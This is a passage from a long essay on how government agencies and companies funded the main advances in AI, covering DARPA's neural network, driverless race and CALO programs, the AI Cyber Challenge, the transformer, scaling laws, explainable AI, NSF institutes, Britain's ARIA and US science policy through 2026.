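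Three years later, Google researchers made attention the basis of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Montreal paper's acknowledgments list NSERC, CIFAR, the Canada Research Chairs and two public computing services. Bahdanau also thanked a German company, Planet Intelligent Systems.

### DARPA's neural network programs

DARPA took a serious interest in neural networks a year after the main backpropagation paper. In the summer of 1987, a conference in San Diego drew about 2,000 people, and a DARPA call for position papers drew nearly 300 responses. The agency asked for a national study, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) gives the results. Bernard Widrow, who had left neural networks for other engineering problems in the 1960s, directed the study. George Heilmeier sat on the steering committee, and Marvin Minsky gave a talk titled "Progress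 in Neural Networks?" Barto, Sutton, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams all served on the panels, so DARPA was learning from people whose main ideas other funders had already paid for.

The panels heard about 250 presentations in five months. They found 77 attempts to apply neural networks, four of which had led to a system in use. The most successful used a single artificial neuron to clean up signals on long-distance telephone lines. The panels blamed a lack of money and slow computers, and warned that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

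The study recommended spending $400 million over eight years, according to Popular Science's *From the archives*. DARPA began with $33 million over 17 months, according to the announcement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). This was a little under half the recommended annual rate. DARPA concentrated on sonar, continuous speech and target recognition. Much of the money was for comparing neural networks with standard statistical methods on speed, accuracy and cost, according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*. This was a sensible way to find out whether the excitement about neural networks was justified.

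DARPA's program lasted eight years. Alspector and Dietterich say that neural networks showed "clear superiority" in its evaluations. They also say that other statistical methods, with better theoretical foundations, dominated machine learning from the 1990s until the 2010s, so the superiority can't have been very general. Joshua Alspector had served on the study's hardware panel, and DARPA supported the article, but he and Dietterich still date the start of DARPA's program to after the discovery of backpropagation.

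The second program, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles, ran from 2004 to 2008. Larry Jackel conceived the program and managed it for three years. He had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs, and in 1987 he had given the neural network study Bell Labs' views on funding for the field. DARPA gave each of eight teams two identical robots and tested their software roughly once a month on courses they had not seen. LeCun, by then at New York University, worked with one of the teams. His group used stereo cameras to identify obstacles close to the robot, then used those examples to train convolutional networks to recognize obstacles farther ahead.

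For the first 18 months, Jackel required teams to drive only 10% faster than the software DARPA had supplied, so that they could try something risky. All eight teams passed, though some still found the monthly tests distracting. By the end of the program, average speeds had tripled and useful vision extended to as much as 100 meters. The program gave convolutional networks a good test when few vision researchers used them, but the networks were already about 15 years old when it began.

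DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) dates its third program to 2010, while Alspector and Dietterich say 2009. The program began at least three years after deep belief networks appeared. Participants came from Stanford, New York University and Montreal, where Ng, LeCun and Bengio worked, and from Berkeley and Penn State. DARPA classed the program as basic research but had surveillance and text analysis in mind. The work produced new methods for finding features in images and for distinguishing the meanings of a word.

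There is little sign that DARPA's program contributed to AlexNet or attention, though it began before both. DARPA wanted networks that would learn from unlabeled data and need far fewer examples, whereas AlexNet learned from more than a million labeled ones. DARPA is not among the funders listed in the attention paper. Its focus on unlabeled data looks better now, since language models learn mostly from unlabeled text.

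Each program therefore came after the idea it was meant to develop. That timing may have been appropriate, because in 1988, 2004 and 2009 neural networks were still the kind of young technology that Azoulay and colleagues think suits DARPA.

### Eight cases compared

| Idea | Who paid | Who chose the question | Was it what the funder had asked for? | Did later AI depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
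| Reinforcement learning, from 1977 | Air Force, then NSF | An Air Force scientist at first, then the researchers | No. The Air Force had asked for a study of Klopf's theory | Yes |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | Navy, System Development Foundation | The researchers, it seems | Apparently not | Yes |
| Convolutional networks, 1989 | AT&T | Shared between company and researchers | Partly. AT&T could use a digit reader | Yes |
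| LSTM, 1997 | German Research Foundation | The researchers | No set problem | Yes, until transformers replaced it in most uses |
| Deep belief networks, 2006 | NSERC, Gatsby, other Canadian funders | The researchers | No set problem | Partly. It revived interest, but the method faded |
| ImageNet, 2009 | Companies, NSF | The researchers | Apparently not | Yes, as a test and as training data |
| AlexNet, 2012 | University of Toronto, where CIFAR and NSERC supported Hinton | The researchers, using ImageNet's test | No set problem | Yes |
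| Attention, 2014 | NSERC, CIFAR, other Canadian funders | The researchers | No set problem | Yes |

No funder had published a problem and invited teams to solve it in any of these cases. On a simple count, curiosity-driven funding accounts for far more of them than problem-driven funding, but that count may be misleading for three reasons.

### Choosing only the winners

These eight ideas are on the list because they succeeded, and a list of failures might look just as curiosity-driven. Barto unintentionally illustrates this problem when he compares research funding to the choice every reinforcement learning system faces between exploiting the best action it knows and exploring others that might be better. Most exploration finds nothing, but it is valuable because it occasionally finds something much better. A study of only the successes can't show whether they were worth the cost of the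 failures. Barto concludes that governments need a mix of basic and applied research.

The list also depends on when someone makes it. A list made in 1985 would have had expert systems near the top, and one made in 2000 would have had the statistical methods that by then dominated speech recognition. ARPA or DARPA would have had a larger part in both lists.

The list is still a fair guide to where the main ideas in present AI came from, because people chose them for their importance, without regard to who had paid for them. But it can't show which kind of funding leads to more discoveries per dollar. To find that out, somebody would have to follow all of one funder's grants, including the forgotten ones. The System Development Foundation would be a good funder to start with, because it has closed, it spent all its money in a known period, and its records fill 170 feet of shelves at Stanford.

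### Military money for open questions

The Air Force paid for the start of reinforcement learning, and the Navy helped pay for backpropagation, so military agencies have supported fundamental research too. For the comparison here, who chose the question matters more than which agency paid, and neither office seems to have asked for a machine.

A Navy form in Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton's *Experiments on learning by back propagation*, a follow-up study at Carnegie Mellon, supports this. It lists the study's funding source as program element 61153N, and the Pentagon uses numbers beginning with 61 for basic research. The Navy was therefore doing on a small scale what NSF does, with money Congress had provided for basic research.

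But military offices did limit what they funded. The Navy's office was interested in training people, and the Air Force project began with one of its own scientists. By then the law required the research they funded to have at least a potential relationship to a military function. These offices chose a broad field and let researchers choose the questions within it, so their funding was somewhat less free than a typical NSF grant but far freer than a DARPA program with milestones.

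### Faster chips and bigger datasets

Hardware may have mattered more than ideas. Hardt and Recht consider machine learning today "surprisingly similar to pattern classification of the 1960s", with a few notable innovations since. Alspector and Dietterich attribute the deep learning revolution to larger datasets, better algorithms and graphics chips, and think earlier researchers couldn't make deep networks work largely because computers were too slow. People who bought video games paid for much of the development of those chips, and people who posted photographs online supplied ImageNet's pictures, though neither group was trying to advance AI.

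The 26 years between the backpropagation paper and AlexNet weaken the case for curiosity-driven funding, because grants for new ideas could not have shortened that delay much if the main obstacle was the speed of computers. But chips and data were not enough by themselves. Everyone who entered the 2012 ImageNet competition had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards. The Toronto team won by a wide margin because it knew how to use them to train a deep convolutional network, and that knowledge came from the earlier research. Researchers also produced ImageNet's labels, which were at least as important as its pictures.

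The chips also provide little support for the case for problem-driven funding. DARPA's 1988 study correctly identified hardware as the bottleneck. It predicted that much of the improvement would come from special neural network chips, gallium arsenide and eventually optical devices. The agency paid for several kinds of specialized chip, but ordinary digital chips improved so fast that they overtook these designs. The program ended around 1996, about 16 years before two gaming graphics cards could do what its planners had hoped for.

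## Robot races, an office assistant and a software contest, 2001 to 2025

Tony Tether, an electrical engineer who had worked for military contractors and the Pentagon, became DARPA's director in June 2001. Language researchers were already used to yearly scores, and Tether demanded measurable progress from most of the agency's researchers. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* reports that his contracts came in phases of 12 to 16 months, each ending in a go/no-go review. Many funding announcements also required an established company to lead the team, so universities could take part only as subcontractors.

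### The dispute over university money

Computer scientists complained for several years that DARPA was abandoning them, but they had only anecdotes. In March 2005 a Senate committee asked the agency for figures. The record of a hearing that May, the House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S* (2005), gives DARPA's answer:

| DARPA money for computer science | 2001 | 2004 |
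|---|---|---|
| Total | $546 million | $583 million |
| Contracts and grants held by universities | $214 million (39%) | $123 million (21%) |
| University work on supercomputers | $67 million | $14 million |
| University work on intelligent software | About $28 million | About $8 million |
| University work on computer security | $20 million | $4 million |

Azoulay and colleagues write that the academic share of DARPA's funding fell by half, but that figure covers only computer science. Tether told the committee that DARPA's funding of universities across all fields had held steady at about $450 million a year. DARPA's small budget for basic research had tripled since 1999.

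Leonard Kleinrock, who had helped develop the ARPANET, turned down a project because DARPA insisted that he employ only American citizens as graduate assistants. Thomas Leighton, an MIT mathematician and co-founder of the internet company Akamai, accused DARPA of abandoning a half-century tradition of basic research, IEEE Spectrum reported. Robert Kahn, who had drawn up the first plan for Strategic Computing, sided with Tether, saying that times had changed.

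DARPA gave the Senate and the House different explanations. It told the Senate that supercomputer research had moved on to construction, that more work was secret, that some software research had matured and that Congress had canceled one of its programs. At the House hearing, Tether said that the money was going to teams from several disciplines. Harsha (2005), in *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus*, recalls that Tether also complained of "hand-wringing" by computer scientists who had little to say about what DARPA should be doing. The committee's chairman asked two witnesses for a list of neglected research, and they agreed to supply one.

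The first explanation is better, because supercomputers alone account for more than half of the decline in the table. But the table overstates the decline, since it leaves out money that universities received as subcontractors. In 2003 those subcontracts came to $75 million across all fields. Some of that would have gone to other disciplines, so it probably doesn't make up for the $91 million that computer scientists had lost.

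Tether did not think open-ended research was DARPA's job. "We're not a research agency; we are a projects agency", he said in a DARPA interview, *Dr. Tony Tether*. When professors wanted money to look for ideas, he told them to try NSF. Many did. Between 2000 and 2004, the number of proposals to NSF's computing directorate more than doubled, and the proposal success rate there fell to 16%, the lowest at NSF. The committee's staff could not tell how much of this DARPA had caused, because computer science departments had also grown.

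Fuchs disagrees with critics who said the old DARPA was dead. She found that managers in the agency's microsystems office were still building networks, but mainly around established companies, whereas in the 1990s they had started with leading academics. The newer approach helps DARPA influence industry but offers little to a professor with an unproven idea.

### Three driverless races

Congress had given DARPA the power to award cash prizes, but for some time Tether could not think of a use for it. Whenever someone suggested a prize, he realized that DARPA could award a contract instead. He settled on driverless vehicles partly because supply convoys without drivers would save soldiers from roadside bombs. Congress also wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Tether hoped a prize would interest American students in engineering, which a contract would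 not do. Ordinary people could buy the car, computers and sensors they needed and had to add only their own ingenuity.

| Race | Course | First prize | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1 million, unclaimed | 15 | None | Carnegie Mellon, about 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | 23 | 5 | Stanford, 6 hours 53 minutes |
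| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | $2 million | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon, a little over 4 hours |

In the first race, one vehicle hit a fence and another went into reverse after reaching some sagebrush. DARPA (2014) recalls announcing a second race the next day. It received 195 applications for the second race, 160 of them from new teams. Officials watched the teams' videos, visited 118 of them and invited 43 to a qualifying event. Five vehicles finished the race, four of them within the ten-hour limit, and all but one of the 23 starters beat the previous year's best distance, according to DARPA (2006).

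The rules of the desert races made the problem easier in two ways. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a list of 2,935 points along the route, with the corridor width and speed limit for each stretch, so no vehicle had to choose its own route. When a fast vehicle caught up with a slow one, officials stopped the slow one, so no vehicle had to pass a moving obstacle. The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, removed the second simplification. Vehicles had to obey California's traffic laws, take turns at intersections and merge with human-driven cars and other robots.

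### How Stanley learned to see farther ahead

Stanford's 2005 vehicle, Stanley, was a Volkswagen with five laser range finders and a color camera on its roof. The lasers could reliably detect obstacles only about 22 meters ahead, which was enough for driving at 25 miles an hour but not at the 35 the team expected to need. The camera had a much longer range, but the apparent color of a desert road changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens, so no fixed description of "road" would work.

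Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, describe how they used the lasers to train the camera while the vehicle was moving:

1. The lasers found a patch of ground, usually 10 to 20 meters ahead, that was free of obstacles.
2. The software worked out where that patch appeared in the camera image and treated its pixels as examples of drivable ground.
3. It grouped the pixels into a few typical colors, recording the average, the spread and the number of pixels for each.
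4. It compared these with the colors it had stored earlier. If a new color was close to a stored one, it merged them. Otherwise it stored the new color and, if its memory was full, dropped the one with the fewest pixels.
5. It marked the rest of the image as drivable wherever the color was close to a stored one and the area connected to the patch.

To merge two colors, the software took a weighted average,

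new average = (m₁μ₁ + m₂μ₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

where each μ is an average color and each m is its number of pixels. Suppose a stored color has a red value of 120, based on 3,000 pixels, and a similar new one has a red value of 140, based on 1,000. The merged value is 125. The software also steadily reduced the old pixel counts, so that recent images mattered more. Merging let Stanley follow gradual changes in the light, and storing new colors let it adapt in less than a second when it drove off pavement onto grass.

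Nobody had to label any pictures, because the lasers supplied the labels. Yann LeCun's group was using stereo cameras in much the same way in another DARPA program at the time. Beyond 50 meters, Stanley's method recognized only 69% of the drivable ground on flat desert roads and 55% in the mountains. The team therefore let the camera control only the speed. If the camera detected no clear road for 40 meters, Stanley slowed to 25 miles an hour and relied on its lasers.

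Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, which would have put it behind one of Carnegie Mellon's vehicles, which finished in 7 hours and 4 minutes.

### From the desert to robotaxis

In 2009 Google started a driverless car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. It hired people from several of the race teams, including Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007. The project became the company Waymo in 2016, and in 2020 it opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix.

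DARPA credits the races with creating "a mindset and research community" that made fleets of driverless vehicles nearly certain. The agency is praising itself, but people did move from the races to Google, which supports the claim. The races' public success also made driverless cars easier to believe in. Researchers in Munich had already run a computer-driven car in motorway traffic in the 1990s, but far fewer people knew about it.

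The races also made teams combine everything in one reliable machine, as DARPA's land vehicle of the 1980s had been meant to do. In December 2004 Stanley could drive about a mile, on average, before a person had to take over. By the following July it could drive 20 miles, and it covered the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure. Academic researchers rarely have a reason to do this kind of work, such as fixing a loose power connection, because it doesn't lead to published papers.

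Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks. A robotaxi also has to recognize cyclists, predict what pedestrians will do and respond to a police officer directing cars around an accident. Waymo needed detailed maps, better sensors, years of testing, billions of dollars and neural networks that could recognize objects far more accurately than any program in 2007. Those networks came largely from the researchers whom Canadian agencies and others had funded without setting them a problem, so both ways of funding research contributed to robotaxis.

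By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that month California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country. DARPA had held the races with military convoys in mind, but the military fell far short of Congress's goal for 2015.

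### CALO and Siri

Tether told the House committee that computer science was moving into "cognitive" computing, in which a computer learns about its user so that the user doesn't have to learn about the computer. DARPA's largest project of this kind was CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, which ran from 2003 to 2008. The research institute SRI International led the project, which involved more than 300 researchers from about 25 universities and companies and reportedly cost $150 million.

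DARPA wanted an assistant for military and office staff that could sort email, schedule meetings, take notes in them and prepare documents, and that would improve at these tasks by watching its user. Each year evaluators compared a version that had been learning from people at work with one that had not. The difference between their scores measured what the assistant had learned, separately from what programmers had built into it. If the evaluators had scored only one version, a team could have raised its score by writing more rules by hand.

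SRI held the main contract for CALO and paid universities out of it, so DARPA's figures for direct university funding leave out that money. Computer scientists had therefore lost less AI money than the table suggests, but they now had to fit their research into somebody else's system.

CALO's researchers published hundreds of papers, and some of the best-known results had little to do with an office assistant. Project members cleaned up and released about half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and researchers still use them to study language and social networks. CALO also helped fund the development of the hierarchical Dirichlet process, a statistical method that can sort documents by topic without the user specifying the number of topics.

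In 2007 SRI set up a company, Siri, to sell a phone assistant. Adam Cheyer, one of its founders, had been a leading engineer on CALO. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone the following year. Siri owed more to CALO's people and general aim than to its research, though people often describe it as CALO's product. The first version relied largely on handwritten models of tasks such as booking a restaurant, used another company's speech recognition, and did little of the learning that DARPA had paid for.

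### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 DARPA announced a two-year contest for systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program fail. It could then earn up to three times as many points for a repair that removed the flaw without breaking the rest of the program.

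The usual way to look for such flaws is fuzzing, or running a program on enormous numbers of partly random inputs until one makes it crash. Fuzzing is fast, but it can miss flaws that only specific inputs reach. For example, if a program reads only files that begin with a particular code, it rejects nearly all random files before they reach the flaw. Most finalists used language models to read the source code, suggest better inputs and write a repair. Ordinary software then checked each repair by rebuilding the program, rerunning the harmful input and running the program's own tests.

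Seven teams reached the final. The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, published these figures for the top three after DARPA announced the results in August 2025:

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Flaws repaired | Spent on language models | Spent on other computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech | 393 | 43 | 31 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 219 | 28 | 19 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
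| Theori | 211 | 34 | 20 | $11,500 | $20,300 |

The other four scored 154, 136, 105 and 10. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, far less than a security expert would charge for the same work.

The teams depended heavily on language models that DARPA had not paid anyone to develop. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for theirs, and language models accounted for between 28% and 53% of the top three teams' computing bills. The teams themselves combined the models with fuzzers and other established tools, and caught the models' mistakes. Team Atlanta's large lead suggests that this work mattered a great deal, since every finalist could use much the same models. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, so that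 anyone could later replace the models with better ones.

### What a prize pays for

A prize lets a funder pay only for success. The 2005 race cost DARPA about $7.8 million to run, plus the $2 million prize. DARPA paid nothing for the work of the other 194 applicants. If it had divided the prize equally among all 195, each would have received about $10,000.

A prize also lets in people a program manager would never have thought to ask. An insurance company in Louisiana entered the Gray Team, which finished fourth in 2005, only 37 minutes behind Stanford. The vehicles from Princeton, Cornell and Caltech all stopped within ten miles. Another small team, Team DAD, drove only 26 miles but had built a rotating sensor with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. The team's founders, who owned the loudspeaker company Velodyne, turned the sensor into a product. Most of the vehicles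 that finished the 2007 race carried one.

But teams had to pay for their attempts with sponsorship or savings, because DARPA did not let them charge expenses to government contracts. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were hardly outsiders. Stanford's team had about 50 members and help from Volkswagen, Intel and a venture capital firm, and Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles with DARPA's money since the 1980s. A prize can make use of such experience, but it would not have paid for the twenty years Carnegie Mellon spent acquiring it.

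DARPA dealt with part of this problem in later contests. It gave some teams in the 2007 race up to $1 million each in advance. In the AI Cyber Challenge, it gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part, and gave each of the seven finalists $2 million a year before the final. The three winners then shared $8.5 million, less than a third of the $29.5 million total. This made the contest closer to an ordinary DARPA program that ended with a public test.

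Paying in advance does not help with ideas that have no immediate use. Stanford compared two ways of teaching Stanley's camera to recognize drivable ground, and the results were inconclusive. The team chose the one that did not need examples of undrivable ground, which are hard to find on a flat lake bed. It also dropped its radar, which had worked very well in tests, because of trouble with the connection to a computer. Both decisions were sensible with a race for $2 million approaching. A researcher with an open grant might have spent a year finding out why neither learning method was clearly better.

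### Did any of these projects produce a fundamental discovery?

By the test used here, DARPA's robot races were an achievement in engineering rather than in science. Stanley's use of one sensor to train another was ingenious, but the statistical methods were already in textbooks, and LeCun's group was pursuing a similar idea without a race to win. DARPA did get the vehicles it had asked for, and an industry grew out of them.

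The AI Cyber Challenge is too recent to judge conclusively, but it was also a contest in combining existing methods. Language models, the most important component, came from companies that had built them for other purposes.

Of the three, CALO came closest to producing an idea as important as backpropagation or attention, although it is the least admired and had no winner. It was large enough to support researchers who were interested in general questions about learning, and some of their work had nothing to do with the assistant. One result, the hierarchical Dirichlet process, became an important tool in statistics and was popular in machine learning for about a decade, but today's AI systems do not depend on it.

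## Public funders after companies took the lead, 2017 to 2026

In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer. Nearly every leading language model now uses some version of this design, so it counts as a fundamental discovery. No public agency had asked for it. Over the next nine years, public funders had to decide what to pay for in a field where companies had far more money and computing power than they did.

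### The transformer

In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to LSTM networks with attention, which let a program use every word of the original sentence. But an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, has to finish processing each word before it starts the next, so a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time. Jakob Uszkoreit, who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" with seven others, proposed dropping the recurrent network and relying on attention alone.

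A transformer turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update its description of a word, it compares that word's query q with the key k of every word in the sentence:

s = (q · k) / √d.

Here q · k means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and d is the length of each list. A high score s means that the other word is relevant. The network then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

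aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)],

and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

In the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it burst", suppose "it" scores 2 with "ball", 1 with "dog" and 0 with "chased", ignoring the other words. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network's new description of "it" comes mostly from "ball". A chip can make these comparisons for all the words at the same time, but doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

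The transformer scored 28.4 on the BLEU scale in a public test of English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems. Training its largest version took three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

Google had an obvious use for better translation, but the researchers chose the design themselves, and several joined the project from other teams because the idea interested them. They also tried the transformer on parsing English sentences and wrote that they planned to extend it to images, sound and video. This was use-inspired basic research, much like Yann LeCun's work on reading digits at Bell Labs. Public money had contributed indirectly. Canadian grants had supported the earlier work on attention, and DARPA had partly funded the IBM researchers who devised BLEU.

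### What kind of research is scaling?

Much of the most influential company research since 2017 has been about making transformers bigger. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well language models of different sizes predicted text. When data and computing were plentiful, the prediction error L followed a simple rule,

L = (c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of weights in the model and c is a constant. Making a model ten times larger therefore cut the error by about 16%. They found similar rules for the amount of text and the amount of computing. In 2022 a group at DeepMind showed that companies had been making their models too big for the text they trained on. Its model with 70 billion weights beat one with 280 billion after training on more than four times as much text, with about the same amount of computing.

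Kaplan was a theoretical physicist, and he looked for a simple law in messy data, as physicists often do. That part of the work was close to curiosity-driven research, but the result gave managers a reason to spend enormous sums on a particular plan. A company that trains a larger transformer pays for the work and chooses the problem and most of the method, so it is more like an army buying trucks to a specification than like DARPA or NSF. Still, no single label fits everything a company laboratory does, because its researchers have many open questions to solve and some have a good deal of freedom.

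Companies also compete to lower a measured error, in their case prediction error, as DARPA's speech teams did with word error rates. Unlike those teams, they don't have to explain their systems to each other. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training method when it released the model in 2023. Such competition can produce rapid progress, but it leaves outsiders with much less to build on.

### The gap in money

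American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development of all kinds, more than triple what government and higher education spend, according to *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a White House report. Most of that isn't for AI. A narrower comparison is with OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page puts the agency's own investment in AI at over $700 million a year. (The page has that title because a September 2026 executive order told agencies to call AI "super intelligence".)

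DARPA's spending on AI is harder to isolate because AI is now part of many of its programs. Its main AI campaign, announced in 2018, cost about $400 million a year. The agency's whole budget was around $4 billion in 2024. Google's parent company spent $49 billion on research and development that year.

These figures exaggerate companies' advantage in finding new ideas, because a large part of their money goes into computing and products. The research behind LSTM needed only a student, a supervisor and a modest grant. But testing whether an idea works in a large model is now expensive, and a university group may never be able to do it. To help, NSF has run a pilot program that gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models. NSF reported that the program had connected more than 600 research teams to these resources by the end of 2025.

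### AI Next and explainable AI

DARPA responded by working on what it thought company methods lacked. In September 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over about five years. Its officials said AI had gone through two waves so far, the first based on handwritten rules and the second on statistical learning. They wanted a third, in which machines would understand context and explain their reasoning. Some of the money went to exploratory projects of up to $1 million, which DARPA aimed to start within three months of announcing a topic.

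DARPA's Learning with Less Labels program set out to cut the labeled data needed to train a model by a factor of a million. This was a good problem to choose, but much of the answer came from companies. In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3, trained on ordinary unlabeled text, could take on many new tasks after seeing a handful of examples. OpenAI had built it by scaling up the statistical methods that DARPA hoped to move beyond.

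Another DARPA program, on common sense, also helped define a problem well enough for others to solve it, and was probably more useful to companies than its planners expected. It helped pay for HellaSwag, a 2019 test in which a system chooses the most sensible way to continue a description of an everyday event. People got about 96% right, while the best model at the time got less than half. Companies adopted the test to measure their language models, and in 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 95% for GPT-4.

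Explainable AI, the best-known program in this area, began before the wider campaign and ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted systems that could explain their decisions without losing accuracy, so that soldiers and intelligence analysts would know when to trust them. Eleven teams built such systems, another group studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory helped with the evaluation. The teams tested their explanations on more than 12,000 people.

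RISE, a method from Boston University, is one way to explain a network's output. It takes a picture that a network has labeled "sheep", hides random parts of it thousands of times, and records the network's confidence in that label each time. The importance of any point is the network's average confidence when that point is visible. If confidence stays high when only the grass is visible, the network has learned to recognize fields rather than sheep. The method needs no access to the network's weights, but it shows only where the evidence is, not how the network uses it.

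The program's managers reported in a review that people preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations helped most when the task was hard and the AI was wrong, and they could do harm if they took too much effort to understand. No single kind of explanation suited everyone. These results are useful for designing such systems, but they are not the general solution that DARPA had wanted.

DARPA's announcement had included a chart in which the most accurate methods were the hardest to explain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, pointed out in 2019 that the chart wasn't based on real data, and argued that for important decisions, such as whether to grant bail, people should use models simple enough to understand in the first place. Her criticism is strong for tables of data, where simple models often do about as well as complicated ones, but weaker for images and language,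 where no simple model comes close.

The program made "explainable AI" a common term and drew many researchers to the subject. But University of Washington researchers outside the program developed two of the field's most widely used tools, LIME and SHAP. LIME appeared in 2016, before the program started, and NSF helped fund SHAP. The program's most lasting technical contribution may be studies by David Bau and colleagues at MIT. They found individual units inside an image-generating network that corresponded to things such as trees, and could remove trees from a picture by switching those units off. This was early work in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, which company laboratories later took up on a much larger scale.

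### NSF's AI institutes

NSF took a middle course between problem-driven and curiosity-driven funding. In 2020 it and the Department of Agriculture started seven National AI Research Institutes, each with about $20 million over five years, and in 2025 NSF committed a further $100 million. NSF announces themes, such as the foundations of machine learning or AI for farming, and groups of universities propose what to study within them. An institute gives researchers more time and more collaborators than an ordinary grant, and NSF does not set it a technical target as DARPA would. However, researchers whose questions fit none of the themes have to look elsewhere for funding.

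### Britain's ARIA

The British government opened the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in January 2023 with £800 million and modeled it largely on DARPA. Its program directors have similar freedom to choose problems and teams. Parliament exempted the agency from freedom of information requests to spare it paperwork. Critics said the exemption would make its failures hard to examine.

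ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, with a budget of £59 million, is an unusually clear example of a problem set in advance. David Dalrymple, the program director, wanted a way to use powerful AI in safety-critical work without having to trust it. The plan had three steps:

1. People write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and state which outcomes are unacceptable.
2. An AI proposes a way of controlling the system, with a proof that, according to the model, the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below a fixed limit.
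3. A much simpler program checks the proof, and the controller runs only if the proof is valid.

One possible use is controlling an electricity grid. The operators would not need to know how the AI designed the controller, since a short program they did understand would have checked the result. But the proof covers only what is in the model of the grid. If the model leaves out the possibility that a storm will bring down two power lines at once, a valid proof offers no protection against it.

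Dalrymple had therefore chosen a method as well as a problem, which was reasonable because few companies were pursuing that method. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a new organization that would develop the AI for the second step. In 2025 it dropped this part of the plan because commercial AI was improving so quickly at mathematics and programming. It concentrated instead on tools for writing the models and checking the proofs, which companies were less likely to supply. ARIA changed course within about two years of starting its program, before spending the £18 million, whereas Japan's Fifth Generation project had kept to its logic machines for ten years while the rest of computing moved on.

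### The 2025 plan for interpretability

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which noted that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It recommended that DARPA lead a program on AI interpretability, control and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a system fail, with help from NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan gave no budget or deadline.

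There is a good case for publicly funding research on how to inspect AI models. A company that published its method would help its rivals, and governments need to be able to check what companies tell them. It is less certain that a DARPA program is the right form. Azoulay and colleagues think DARPA's approach needs measurable goals. Robustness has one, since testers can count how many attacks succeed, but there is no agreed measure of how well people understand a network. The explainable AI program had to settle for testing whether explanations helped people do a task.

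The proposal did not become one of the administration's main projects. A year later, the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* gave five examples of national scientific missions: doubling research productivity with AI, a quantum computer, fusion power, a return to the moon, and semiconductors. DARPA's MATHBAC solicitation, on how AI agents communicate, is related but much narrower. NSF had already made a smaller investment in 2024, giving $9 million to a Northeastern University project that lets researchers examine the inner workings of large open models. Bau, whose earlier work DARPA had supported, leads the project.

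### The White House report of July 2026

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published *Science: A New Golden Age* on July 21, 2026, as a successor to Bush's 1945 report. He cites the transformer and the transistor as great inventions from company laboratories. He also argues, citing Stokes, that many discoveries now come from moving back and forth between basic and applied work.

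He wants more agencies like DARPA, in which managers make bold bets. He also wants independent teams that work on one technical obstacle for a limited time, and institutes where scientists can pursue fundamental questions for many years. He writes that prizes are good when the goal is clear but "ill-suited for open-ended, curiosity-driven research". He says a funder has to judge when direction will speed up research and when "the fog is too thick for anything but an exploratory search".

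That is sensible advice, though Kratsios offers no rule for telling the two situations apart. His view of accountability also favors problem-driven funding. He thinks elected officials should decide which lines of inquiry best serve national priorities, and that scientists who take federal money should be free to design the research to achieve those objectives. Researchers could then choose their methods but not necessarily their questions. Truman vetoed an early bill for NSF over a similar question of political control.

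The day after the report came out, Democrats on the House Science Committee criticized major disruptions to research grants and asked whether Kratsios's office was overriding NSF's decisions on awards (McKenzie, 2026, *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*). Kratsios denied that his office reviewed individual NSF grants, but Representative George Whitesides of California said his own office had information to the contrary. If Whitesides is right, officials are choosing among research questions that NSF's procedures leave to researchers and reviewers.

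### X-Labs

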